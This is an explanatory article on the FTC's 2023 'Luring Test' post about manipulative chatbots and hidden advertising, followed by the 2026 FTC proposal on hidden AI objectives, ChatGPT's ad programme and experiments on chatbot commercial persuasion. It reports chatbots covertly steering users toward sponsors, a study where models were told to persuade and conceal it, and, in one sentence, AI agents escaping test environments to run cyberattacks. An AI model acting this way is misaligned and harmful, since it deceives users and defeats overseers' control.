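# The FTC's "Luring Test" Post of May 2023 on Manipulative Chatbots and Hidden Advertising

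## What the post said and the law behind it

*The Luring Test: AI and the engineering of consumer trust* is a short article that Michael Atleson, a staff attorney at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), published on the agency's Business Blog on 1 May 2023. He warned companies not to use generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request, to exploit people's trust in humanlike chatbots and push users into choices that harm them. He also warned against putting paid recommendations in a chatbot's answers without marking them as paid. The title puns on the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal for judging whether a machine can pass for a human. The post later won an award, and the FTC removed it from its website in 2025.

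The FTC enforces federal consumer protection and competition law. Its broadest consumer protection power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". That wording is not tied to any technology, and the FTC has long used it in fields where Congress gave it no specific authority, such as adults' privacy online, as the law firm Mintz noted in *AI Regulation is Here. Are you Prepared?* (2023). Atleson relied on this breadth to argue that existing law already covered chatbots, and he did not ask for a new one.

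### The setting in spring 2023

OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier, and JD Supra's *Deciphering the Recent FTC Trilogy*, a lawyer's commentary on the FTC's AI posts, described an "explosion" in consumer adoption of AI tools. Atleson worked in the FTC's Division of Advertising Practices. According to the biographical note *Michael Atleson*, he joined the agency in 2006 and wrote its 2022 report to Congress on using AI against online harms.

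He had already published two posts on AI that year. In February he told marketers not to exaggerate what their AI products could do, or to advertise AI that a product did not contain. In March, the FTC's *Chatbots, deepfakes, and voice clones* covered fraud, including cloned voices, fake reviews, and phishing emails written by chatbots. He argued that the FTC Act can reach anyone who makes or sells a tool that is "effectively designed to deceive", even if deception is not its intended purpose. He also asked developers whether a helpful tool "really needs to emulate humans" or would work just as well acting like a bot. He raised that question only in passing, but it became the main subject of the May post.

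Technology companies were meanwhile cutting staff who might have raised such questions internally. Nextgov's *FTC Issues Warning About Generative AI Misuse* (2023) cites a March report in The Washington Post that Microsoft, Twitch and Twitter had laid off AI ethics staff.

### The argument

Atleson opens with the 2014 film *Ex Machina*, in which a robot manipulates a man into freeing it and leaves him locked up in its place. He writes that the robot's makers designed it to manipulate the man's emotions, "and, oops, that's what it did". With this joke, he places the responsibility on the designer. He concedes that the plot is fiction, but companies do look for new ways to persuade people, and the FTC has jurisdiction when they do so commercially.

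Atleson then explains why a chatbot might persuade better than a banner ad. Many chatbots answer in confident language even when the answer is fictional. Users may also show automation bias, which means they trust a machine's answer too much because the machine seems neutral. Designers encourage anthropomorphism, or treating a machine as if it had human thoughts or loyalties, when they make a chatbot say "I" and use emojis. People could then think they are talking with "something that understands them and is on their side". Atleson gives no figures for the size of these effects, so this part of the post only describes a plausible mechanism.

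He calls the result "unearned human trust". A human adviser usually has to earn trust through a record of good advice or a revocable licence, but a chatbot's owner may gain it on the first day from the tone of the replies, and can then sell access to that trust.

Atleson writes that the FTC is worried firms will use this trust to steer people unfairly or deceptively, "deliberately or not", into harmful decisions about money, health, education, housing or work. A company that trains its chatbot to maximise sales is therefore not excused because it never checked how the chatbot achieves them. He mentions ads customised to specific people as one novel use that calls for care. A practice can be illegal even if it harms only some customers. Those customers also need not belong to a group that discrimination law protects. The law firm WilmerHale, in *FTC Warns Companies about Generative AI* (2023),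 singled out this last point as significant for clients, presumably because much of the earlier official concern about AI had been about discrimination.

Atleson comes closest to a definition when he says that manipulation can be deceptive or unfair when it leads people into "actions contrary to their intended goals". This describes the problem well, but neither legal test includes it. For example, an impulse purchase may run against a shopper's goals, but the shop has usually broken no law.

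The warning about advertising is more concrete. Marketers can place ads inside a generative AI feature just as they do in search results. Atleson draws on older FTC guidance about online ads and writes that "it should always be clear that an ad is an ad". He says AI output should distinguish paid content from organic content, which the system would have produced without payment. People should also know if a commercial relationship is steering them towards a particular website, provider or product. This covers more than labelling ad slots, because a chatbot can favour a sponsor by mentioning its hotel first, without showing anything that looks like an ad.

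He adds that people should "certainly" know whether they are communicating with a person or a machine, but the law is less clear on this. *FTC Warns About "AI and the Engineering of Consumer Trust"*, on the lawyers' blog Advertising Law Updates, asked whether consumers always have that right when nobody has materially deceived them or done them substantial harm. Under Section 5 alone, they probably don't. For example, a customer has a weak complaint if an automated agent gives her a correct delivery date and she would have acted no differently had she known it was a machine. California law does require disclosure in some cases, as the law firm Perkins Coie pointed out in *The FTC Can't Stop Talking about AI*.

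The post closes by advising that, with so many concerns about AI, this is perhaps not the best time for companies to fire the people responsible for AI ethics. Atleson remarks that if the FTC investigates and a company wants to show that it assessed its risks properly, such cuts "might not be a good look". He suggests it would look better to have a risk assessment that covers foreseeable downstream uses, training for staff and contractors, and monitoring of what a tool does once people are using it. For consumers, he quotes the musician Prince, who said in 1999, "Don't let the computer use you."

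### The tests for deception and unfairness

Both tests are decades older than chatbots. The FTC set out the three-part deception test in a 1983 policy statement. First, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges this from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably under the circumstances, so a misunderstanding that only a careless reader would have does not normally count. Third, the point must be material, which the FTC (2016) explained as likely to affect what the consumer does or decides. The agency does not have to prove that anybody lost money, according to a legal outline by the advertisers' association ANA (2025).

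The FTC's unfairness power has a more troubled history. In the 1970s the Commission used it against practices it thought violated "public policy", and Congress objected. The FTC responded in 1980 with a policy statement that tied unfairness to consumer injury, and Congress wrote the same principles into the statute in 1994, according to a later FTC account. A practice is now unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

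Atleson first says that a practice is unfair "if it causes more harm than good", then gives the full test in the next sentence, beginning "to be more specific". An overpriced airport sandwich may meet the short version but fail the full test, because the harm is small and the buyer could have brought lunch from home. The short version weighs harm against benefit but omits the requirement that consumers could not have protected themselves, which is often where a company has its best defence. WilmerHale's summary for clients repeated only the short version.

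The post's appeal to unfairness was also new. Atleson's February and March posts had dealt mainly with deception, which involves misleading statements or omissions. Unfairness can cover a design that contains no false statement, which matters because a chatbot can win people over by sounding like a friend without saying anything untrue.

### The cases he relied on

Atleson wrote that design elements that trick people into harmful choices are common in FTC cases. He cited recent actions on financial offers, in-game purchases and attempts to cancel services. His text does not name them, but the descriptions fit three cases that the FTC announced between September and December 2022.

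The financial case is probably Credit Karma, a credit services company. According to the FTC (2022), it told consumers that they were "pre-approved" for credit cards or had "90% odds" of approval, when many of them did not qualify. The company had to pay $3 million, which was to go to people who had wasted time applying. The cancellation case is probably Vonage, an internet telephone provider that paid $100 million after the FTC accused it of trapping customers who tried to leave.

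The post's mention of in-game purchases probably refers to the FTC's case against Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. The FTC alleged that Epic saved players' card details and charged them without a confirmation step, put preview buttons close to purchase buttons, and locked the accounts of people who tried to reverse charges. The law firm Akin Gump lists these features in *The New Consumer Data Privacy Trap* and puts Epic's payment over the charges at $245 million.

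The FTC called such designs dark patterns, meaning features that trick or press people into choices they would not otherwise make. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, criticised the label in *The FTC's Efforts to Label Practices "Dark Patterns"* (2023). It argued that the two violations in the Epic complaint, charging people without their express consent and penalising those who disputed charges, did not depend on a confusing purchase screen. ITIF has a point about the legal counts, although the buttons and the missing confirmation step help to explain how the unwanted charges happened. The three cases therefore support Atleson's claim that the FTC examines design. They give much less support to the idea that persuasive design is illegal by itself, and none of them involved a chatbot.

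Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, made a better argument for the analogy four months later. In a speech to the advertising industry, *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation* (2023), Levine said that dark patterns differ from an ordinary false claim because companies can watch how people respond, keep adjusting the interface, and even fit it to individuals. Levine was talking about buttons and countdown clocks, but a chatbot that words every reply for one user takes the same process much further.

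### A loan recommendation under both tests

To see how the tests work, suppose someone asks a free, general-purpose chatbot how to pay for a new roof. It recommends a $10,000 loan from one lender without mentioning that the lender pays the chatbot's owner a commission for every borrower. A rival would have lent the same person the money at a rate two percentage points lower, so the recommendation costs the borrower about $200 in the first year.

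Deception depends on what the user believes about the advice. The chatbot has said nothing false about the loan, so the FTC would rely on its failure to disclose the commission. If the chatbot were on the lender's own website, under the lender's logo, a reasonable person would expect a sales pitch, and the omission would mislead hardly anyone. But someone who has used a general assistant all week for recipes and tax questions will probably take the recommendation as its best answer, and Atleson's points about confident language and apparent loyalty help show why that belief is reasonable. The commission is very likely material too, since most people who learned of it would check at least one other lender. The $200 makes that easier to argue, but the FTC would not have to prove the loss.

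To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show that injury occurred or was likely. A $200 loss is small for one household, but the FTC can add up small losses across many people. If 100,000 users took the loan, the first-year total would be $20 million.

It is harder to say whether borrowers could reasonably have avoided the loss. The company would argue that lenders publish their rates, that comparing them takes ten minutes, and that nobody forced borrowers to sign. The FTC would reply that a borrower who thinks she has just received neutral advice has no reason to compare rates. The outcome depends on whether the chatbot claimed to have compared lenders, whether it discouraged her from checking further, and whether she could switch later without a penalty.

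The company could also point to benefits, since commissions may keep the chatbot free. But the FTC is challenging the concealment of the commission, and a disclosed commission could pay for the same service. If disclosure would drive away most borrowers, that mainly confirms the commission was material. On these facts, a deception case looks much easier to bring.

A clear disclosure would change most of this. Suppose a line directly above the recommendation tells the user that the lender pays for it and that other lenders may charge less. That corrects the omission and gives the user a reason and an opportunity to look elsewhere, which makes the extra cost avoidable. The same line buried in the terms of service would do neither. Unlike a printed ad, a chatbot can also answer follow-up questions, and a label would not correct a false answer. If the user asks whether this is the cheapest loan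 available and the chatbot wrongly says yes, the company has a new deception problem, however prominent the label was.

### What legal force the post had

The post announced no new rule, and could not have. Only Section 5 itself binds companies here. Formal policy statements, like those of 1980 and 1983, rank below the statute. They give the Commission's own view of how it uses its authority, and it adopted them without public comment, as the FTC's *Statement of Enforcement Principles Regarding "Unfair Methods of Competition"* explains. A staff post ranks lower still. It shows how FTC employees read the law, and it binds neither companies nor the commissioners. Even Levine, who ran the bureau, attached a note to his speech saying the views were his own and not necessarily the Commission's.

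Ignoring Atleson's advice was therefore not itself illegal. To win a case, the FTC would still have to prove every part of one of the two tests, using evidence about a particular product. The commentary on JD Supra noted the "big difference" between "somewhat grandiose statements" in blog posts and actual law enforcement.

In practice the post carried more weight than that ranking suggests. The FTC described its AI posts as "clear and unequivocal messages from the FTC to industry" that consumer protection law has no exception for AI. Agencies do not usually describe one lawyer's opinion that way. Under Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time, the agency used the Business Blog aggressively "to push the law", in the words of Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026). Law firms sent their clients summaries within days. Section 5 does not require companies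 to employ ethicists, but companies had reason to heed the post's remark about ethics teams, because the people who wrote and approved such posts worked for the agency that would decide which companies to investigate.

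## How the post was received, removed and followed by a new FTC proposal

Much of the early response to *The Luring Test* came from lawyers who advise companies, though Nextgov, which covers technology in government, also reported on it. Law firms read the post more as a forecast of enforcement than as news. Perkins Coie and a commentator on JD Supra both treated it as one of a series, and three posts between February and May made enforcement look more likely than one post would have.

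### An award, and a complaint about blog posts

Atleson's opening passage about *Ex Machina* also won a place in the Reporting on AI Hall of Fame, run by Aspen Digital, a programme of the nonprofit Aspen Institute. Aspen Digital (2023) asked the public for excellent descriptions of AI in reporting from 2023, considered hundreds of excerpts from more than 80 publications, from student papers to the international press, and chose 15. The judges praised Atleson because he "centers companies as designers of AI tools", named the kind of tool he meant and said that companies wanted it to persuade people.

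The FTC noted in its own announcement that the post was "the only award winner from a government agency". It also liked how "luring" recalled the law's ban on deceptive and unfair practices. The prize was for clear description, so it is little evidence that Atleson had the law right.

JD Supra's complaint about "grandiose" blog posts points to a real problem with this kind of guidance. A cautious company may redesign a product because of a staff post, even though commissioners do not vote on the post, the public does not comment on it first, and the company generally cannot ask a court to review it.

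One defence of such posts is that they bind nobody and let companies learn what enforcement staff are thinking before they face a complaint. This is a good defence of Atleson's advice on ads, which applied older guidance to a new format, but a weaker one of his loose definition of manipulation, which left companies to guess when persuasion becomes a violation.

### The removal in March 2025

An agency can also easily withdraw guidance published on a blog. On 18 March 2025, WIRED reported that more than 300 posts from the Biden years had disappeared from the FTC's website, including *The Luring Test*. By then, Andrew Ferguson chaired the agency under President Trump. According to a summary of WIRED's report by the news site Common Dreams, the missing material covered four years and included posts about the FTC's privacy cases against Amazon and Microsoft. Common Dreams later reported the deletion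 of another article, written by staff from the FTC's Office of Technology and from Atleson's division.

A former FTC official told WIRED that the removals raised concerns under federal records law, which requires agencies to preserve records of their work. The FTC may have complied with the law if it kept copies of the posts in its files. It did not explain the removals, so outsiders cannot tell whether it kept copies or whether its lawyers now disagree with what the posts said. It could have put a notice above any post it no longer agreed with, so that companies would know which advice still held.

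Web archives hold copies of the post, and Aspen Digital reproduces the passage that won the prize. The FTC's announcement of the award seems to have stayed online longer than the post, since one copy of the announcement dates from November 2025, eight months after the post was removed. That copy still refers readers to the *Luring Test* post for links to the rest of the series.

Deleting the posts did not change companies' legal duties, because Section 5 is a statute passed by Congress. A chatbot owner who hid a lender's commission in April 2025 was breaking the same law, under the same test, as one who hid it in April 2024. The FTC may have become less likely to bring the case, but a later Commission still could. People outside the agency can also keep using the guidance, as Senator Ed Markey did when he cited deleted FTC advice about advertising.

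### The proposed policy statement of July 2026

Ferguson's FTC itself addressed hidden aims in AI systems on 1 July 2026, when it published a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy". The commissioners approved it 2-0 and invited comments until 31 July. The proposal responded to President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, which directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies to AI models and to address state laws that require companies to alter accurate output, according to the law blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026). The proposal deals with the aims that companies design their products to pursue. Earlier FTC work on AI had mostly dealt with false claims about what a product could do, according to Inside Privacy (2026), another law blog.

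The FTC reasons that AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. It cites marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner". Consumers therefore expect answers free of undisclosed aims, and they rely on those answers. The FTC also cites a figure from a *Forbes* article that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI output without checking it. If a company steers its system towards what the FTC calls "unexpected objectives" without telling users, it has probably misled them about something that matters to them.

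A wrong answer that comes from the real limits of the technology does not by itself break Section 5, as the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) told clients, although a company that understates how often its system errs could still be liable. The FTC also does not object when companies block illegal content or prevent cyberattacks. The exemption for errors makes sense but could be hard to apply, because a chatbot that recommends a bad hotel by mistake may give the same answer as one whose owner trained it to favour that hotel. To tell them apart, the FTC would need the company's training instructions or internal messages.

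A company can lawfully steer its system if it tells users clearly enough, which takes more than a line in the terms of service or a single notice in small print. The law firm Spencer Fane explains that the notice must be more prominent the further the system departs from what users expect. Another law firm, Steptoe (2026), advised companies to check whether their public statements about accuracy match their models' training objectives.

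Most of the FTC's examples concern politics. The agency imagines a developer who trains a model to correct "historical injustices", or a company that puts "equity" ahead of accuracy. All but one of the examples are hypothetical, according to the law firm BCLP (2026).

The FTC also singles out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which banned "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that might lead to decisions disfavouring people. In its press release, the FTC (2026) said that the law appears to coerce companies into serving the state's ideological objectives, and that federal law overrides it where they conflict. Colorado had already repealed the law by then, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

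### Whether the theory covers paid answers

The proposal's reasoning applies to a hidden commission at least as well as to a hidden ideology. The phrase "unexpected objectives" is general, and a company's motive does not matter in a deception case. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026), a long and mostly critical filing, accepts the point about motive as settled law. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication for advertisers, read the proposal as a warning against systems that quietly favour one output over another.

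Under the 2026 theory, the FTC might not need to examine how the chatbot that steered the homeowner to a costly roof loan presented itself, because the agency attributes the same promise to the whole industry. If a court accepted that theory, the case would be easier to bring.

But free online services commonly carry advertising, so the company could argue that users expect some commercial influence and that a commission is not "unexpected." The FTC's press release does not settle the matter because it focuses on ideological aims.

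Atleson had worried about a seller's hidden aim, such as a commission or a sales target. In 2026 the FTC was mainly concerned with the politics of developers and of the states that regulate them. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) also applies only the ban on deceptive practices, whereas Atleson invoked unfairness as well. The agency therefore does not have to prove injury, but the statement leaves out designs that harm people without misleading them. If a chatbot openly introduced itself as a lender's sales agent and then pressed a frightened borrower for an hour until she signed, a deception case would be hard to bring, while Atleson's reading would at least leave room for an unfairness case.

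The deleted post and the proposal also differ on disclosure, and the post gives better advice for paid answers. Atleson wanted companies to mark the paid part of an answer so that users could tell it from the organic part. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the FTC asked in 2026 for repeated and conspicuous notice that a system puts certain objectives ahead of what users request. A permanent banner saying that an assistant sometimes favours commercial partners might satisfy that. But the homeowner would still not know whether the lender had paid for this recommendation, which she needs to know before she signs.

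### The arguments over the proposal

One argument for the proposal is that users cannot see what a company has trained a system to pursue. Someone can check whether a drug has a side effect, but not why the chatbot mentioned that drug and left out a cheaper one. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a think tank's comment, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people now use them for financial, legal and medical questions. Sayyed agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when its designers had materially different aims from the ones users expect. The remedy is also fairly mild, since a company that discloses its design can keep it.

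In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) complained that the FTC did not identify one false advertisement or one misled consumer. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group that also objected to the proposal, acknowledged that the law does not require the FTC to prove that a particular consumer was deceived. The FTC must still show that a reasonable consumer was likely to be deceived.

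Sayyed argues this point more carefully. Under the 1983 policy, when the meaning of an implied claim is not obvious, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as surveys, that reasonable people understand the claim as the FTC does. Slogans like "Like an expert in your pocket" look more like puffery, the legal term for vague boasts nobody takes literally. The 90% figure does not provide the missing evidence either, because it shows only that people rely on the answers. A user may skip the checking because she is in a hurry, without believing anything in particular about how the company trained the model.

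Sayyed suggests that the FTC first collect evidence using its power to demand information from companies, as it did in 2025 with makers of companion chatbots. That seems sensible. A survey asking users whether they think a chatbot's recommendations are for sale would cost little and be useful in either kind of case.

The FTC also assumes that all users expect roughly the same thing. Some may want a system to balance accuracy against safety, legality or tone. The FTC concedes that systems often pursue several objectives at once without surprising anyone, and that the line is hard to draw. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that the agency misunderstands how developers build these systems.

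*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint filing by those two advocacy groups and EFF, explains why there is no neutral version of a model for a developer to depart from. A model that has had only its initial training on text is not much use for many tasks. Developers train it further, partly by having people say which answers they prefer, and this involves judgements about what a good answer is. Even two good counsellors, for example, might disagree about the best answer to a request for marriage advice. Developers may also have good reasons to intervene, such as correcting a system's bias. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the idea that such corrections make a system less accurate.

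This objection mostly does not apply to paid recommendations, because it is possible to show that a lender paid for an answer about roof loans without defining the best possible answer.

The three advocacy groups object mainly on constitutional grounds, arguing that decisions about how a model answers are a form of editorial judgement, which the First Amendment protects from government interference. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about what to display as protected expression. They ask readers to imagine a federal agency telling newspapers to drop an undisclosed ideology or print a permanent disclaimer. They add that a future Commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety.

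Sayyed is more cautious, because *Moody* did not decide how the First Amendment applies to AI training and output, but thinks the one-sided examples make a challenge more likely. A user whose chatbot refuses a lawful request on safety grounds also doesn't get what she asked for. Yet the FTC exempts some of these refusals without considering what she expected, while treating the pursuit of "equity" as suspect. If undisclosed steering is deceptive, the same rule should apply whatever the aim.

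The free-speech objection is strong when the FTC proposes to judge answers about history or politics, but weaker when it regulates advertising. The government can require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, and "this lender paid us" is a plain statement of fact. The advocacy groups accept that the FTC may police marketing claims but say it may not regulate the substance of what AI systems tell people. An undisclosed paid recommendation from a chatbot falls into both categories, and the groups' filing would be more persuasive if it addressed that overlap.

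Sayyed's argument about state law seems more convincing. A company could follow a state's discrimination rules and tell users that it does. By the FTC's own account, that disclosure would prevent deception, so the company could obey both the state and the FTC. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) went further and asked the FTC to withdraw the whole statement, which it said aligned the agency with a political agenda.

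As of early December 2026, the FTC appears not to have issued a final version of its proposed statement. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) pointed out that even a final statement would create no new duties. BCLP found it curious that the agency had asked for comments on such a weak form of guidance. The request did, however, let critics object before the Commission settled its position, which nobody could do with Atleson's post.

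### The investigation confirmed in September 2026

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry also covers METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and that the FTC expected to demand information within weeks.

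Little evidence suggests that the investigation is enforcement of the 2023 warnings. CBS News linked it to wider fears about AI safety and to incidents in which the companies' AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson declined to say more. The agency may still ask about advertising or emotional manipulation, but it has not publicly said that it will, and it has not accused any of the companies of breaking Section 5.

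## Advertising in chatbot answers

Atleson based his rule that AI output should separate organic from paid content on FTC guidance for older formats. In 2013 FTC staff wrote to search engine companies about their labels for paid results. They wanted each label to state explicitly that the result is advertising, in type large enough to notice, next to the result. They also wanted search engines that read results aloud to read the disclosure aloud. In December 2015 the FTC took the same approach to native ads, which are ads made to look like the articles or posts around them. Under its policy statement, an ad is deceptive if its format misleads reasonable people about who is behind it, even if every claim in the ad is true.

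An FTC guide for businesses from the same month recommended plain labels such as "Ad" or "Advertisement". It warned against "Promoted" as ambiguous and noted that readers may take "Sponsored by" to mean that a company funded an article without influencing it. The FTC wrote this advice for ads that have a definite place on a page, where a label can appear beside them.

### How ChatGPT's ads work

Microsoft began showing ads in Bing Chat in 2023, and *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reproduces some examples. OpenAI's plan to bring ads to ChatGPT is a much bigger test of Atleson's rule. The company announced the plan and set out principles for the ads on 16 January 2026, then started a US trial on 9 February.

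According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT shows ads to logged-in adults on the free tier and on Go, a low-cost subscription. More expensive plans have no ads, and free users can opt out by accepting fewer daily messages. OpenAI says it does not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be under 18, and that ads cannot appear near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics.

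OpenAI picks an ad by matching advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with ads. Someone researching recipes may see an ad for a meal kit. Advertisers get total views and clicks but not the chats.

OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT through an auction. Its help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price", and suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Such auctions usually multiply each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. If one lender bids $5 with a relevance score of 0.4 and another bids $3 with a score of 0.8, the second lender wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays $2.50 for a click. A higher bid therefore helps an advertiser but doesn't guarantee that its ad will appear.

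Ads in ChatGPT appear below the answer, visually separate from it and labeled "sponsored." Each ad is a small card. *CHO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for ranking such ads, lists limits of 50 characters for the title and 100 for the description.

By 11 August, ChatGPT's advertising programme had reached the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported annualised revenue of $1 billion. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the expansion brought the total to 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

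Ad formats are also changing. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September, announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let users who click an ad talk to a chatbot sponsored by the business.

### Checking the ads against Atleson's rule

Atleson wanted ads to be clearly recognizable as ads. The standard ChatGPT ad card does this well, as anyone with a free account can check. Its label, "Sponsored", is not the one the 2015 guide most recommends, but a card with a brand, a product and a price is hard to mistake for an article that a company merely funded.

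Outsiders can also study who sees which ads. Emma Lurie and three colleagues created 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. *CHO-Bench* reports that they recorded 3,602 ad observations across 127,801 US conversations, or fewer than three per hundred.

Atleson also wanted users to be able to tell paid from organic output. ChatGPT's ad card is visibly separate from the answer above it, but users have to trust OpenAI that the answer is organic. OpenAI promises that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". It also says that ad selection runs separately from the system that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). That design makes the promise more believable, but the benefit EconoTimes describes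 is that a fault in the ad system does not delay an answer. Separate systems would not stop a company from training its model to favour a sponsor months earlier.

Outside researchers could partly test whether advertising affects ChatGPT's recommendations by recording how often it recommends a brand before and after the brand starts advertising, and comparing it with similar brands that never do. A sudden jump would be suspicious. Finding no jump would rule out only large effects, because answers also change whenever OpenAI updates the model, which could hide smaller ones.

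The promise does have legal value. In the roof-loan example, the FTC had to argue about what users assume when a chatbot recommends a lender. OpenAI has explicitly told its users that ads do not affect answers, so if that turned out to be false, the FTC could cite the statement itself as a false claim.

Atleson's last requirement was that people know when a commercial relationship is steering them towards a particular provider or product. This covers more than OpenAI's promise, which is about ads. A commission on purchases made inside the chat is not an ad, but it gives the company a reason to prefer one shop over another, and users would need to know if it affected the answer.

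### Senator Markey's questions about training

Senator Edward Markey wrote to AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, on 22 January 2026, six days after OpenAI's announcement. In the letters (Senator Markey's office, 2026), he credits OpenAI with "important safeguards", such as putting ads below answers. He also asks about influence that no label would reveal. For example, a company could pay a developer to train a chatbot more heavily on certain commercial content, and a user "may have no way of even knowing" that the payment had affected a reply.

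Markey asked OpenAI whether it had made, or intended to make, any agreements "for advertising purposes" that would influence how ChatGPT is trained or what it recommends. Under that wording, a company could leave a deal with a retailer out of its answer by describing it as data licensing. In a later, stricter question, he asked OpenAI to commit to making no commercial agreements that would influence training in ways that could steer users towards particular products without clear disclosure. He also asked what users would be told if a commercial relationship influenced a response, and how the company would check that these disclosures work.

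He wanted answers by 12 February. In its launch announcement on 9 February, OpenAI repeated that ads do not influence answers but did not address agreements about training.

The letters contain some small mistakes. Markey overlooks Bing Chat when he calls OpenAI's plan the first by a major AI company to put ads in a chatbot. He also cites an FTC warning in "a now-deleted 2023 blog post", which seems to be *The Luring Test*, but his footnote cites "Succor borne every minute", Atleson's sequel from June 2024.

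### The case for labelled ads, and what rivals chose

OpenAI mainly argues that ads pay for free access. Running ChatGPT for more than a billion people a week is expensive, and without ads the free version would probably be slower, more limited or less capable. OpenAI adds that people often use ChatGPT to compare options, when a relevant ad can show them something they would have missed. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said people rarely dismissed the ads.

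The first argument is good, especially for people who cannot afford a subscription, though they are also the people who see the ads. The March figures are weaker evidence because they are OpenAI's own measures, and a low dismissal rate may just mean that people ignore the ads.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares the different choices other companies had made as of May 2026. Microsoft puts ads below the answer in Copilot, as OpenAI does, but adds a line explaining how the ad relates to the conversation. Google can place ads above or below its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results, and in some countries inside them. Meta may use conversations with its assistant to choose ads elsewhere on its platforms, and has not disclosed any paid placement in the chat itself. Perplexity says advertisers cannot buy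 a place in its product listings. Anthropic has promised that Claude will have no ads and that advertisers will not influence its answers.

Google's ads inside the summary are the hardest to reconcile with Atleson's rule, because readers have to notice the label in the middle of the text they came to read. But Qiu and Mei found no major company that disclosed selling space within the generated sentences.

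### Whether a label protects people

Tang and colleagues ran an early experiment on ads in chatbot replies, later published as *Ads that Talk Back*. They built a chatbot that mentioned products in its answers and gave 179 people either that version, the same version with an advertising disclosure, or one without ads. People rated the replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the ad-free ones. Among those given the version with the disclosure, 49% still did not notice any ads, and very few clicked on the disclosure. Several asked the chatbot about the ads instead, which suggests that a chatbot should be able to answer such questions truthfully.

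Two years later, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) published a much larger study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They ran two experiments with 2,012 American eBook readers and registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real books and picked one to receive afterwards. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most participants did not know that the software had randomly marked a fifth of the books they saw as sponsored.

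The researchers varied how strongly the system promoted the sponsored books, then asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. The detection score is the average of these scores.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
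|---|---|---|
| Top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a label and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would give about 20%. Moving from search to chat made only a small difference by itself, which was not statistically significant. Telling the model to sell had a large effect. The effect was similar for all five models, so it is unlikely to be specific to one company's product.

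Salvi and colleagues also examined how the models persuaded people. The persuading chatbots praised sponsored books in almost every case, but the conversations that ended in a sponsored choice differed more in how the chatbot treated the other books, which it described with caveats or in a flat line or two. The researchers did not control these tactics separately, so they cannot say for certain which caused the choices. Outright false claims were rare. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a regulator who checks only whether a chatbot's statements about the sponsor are true will miss much of the persuasion.

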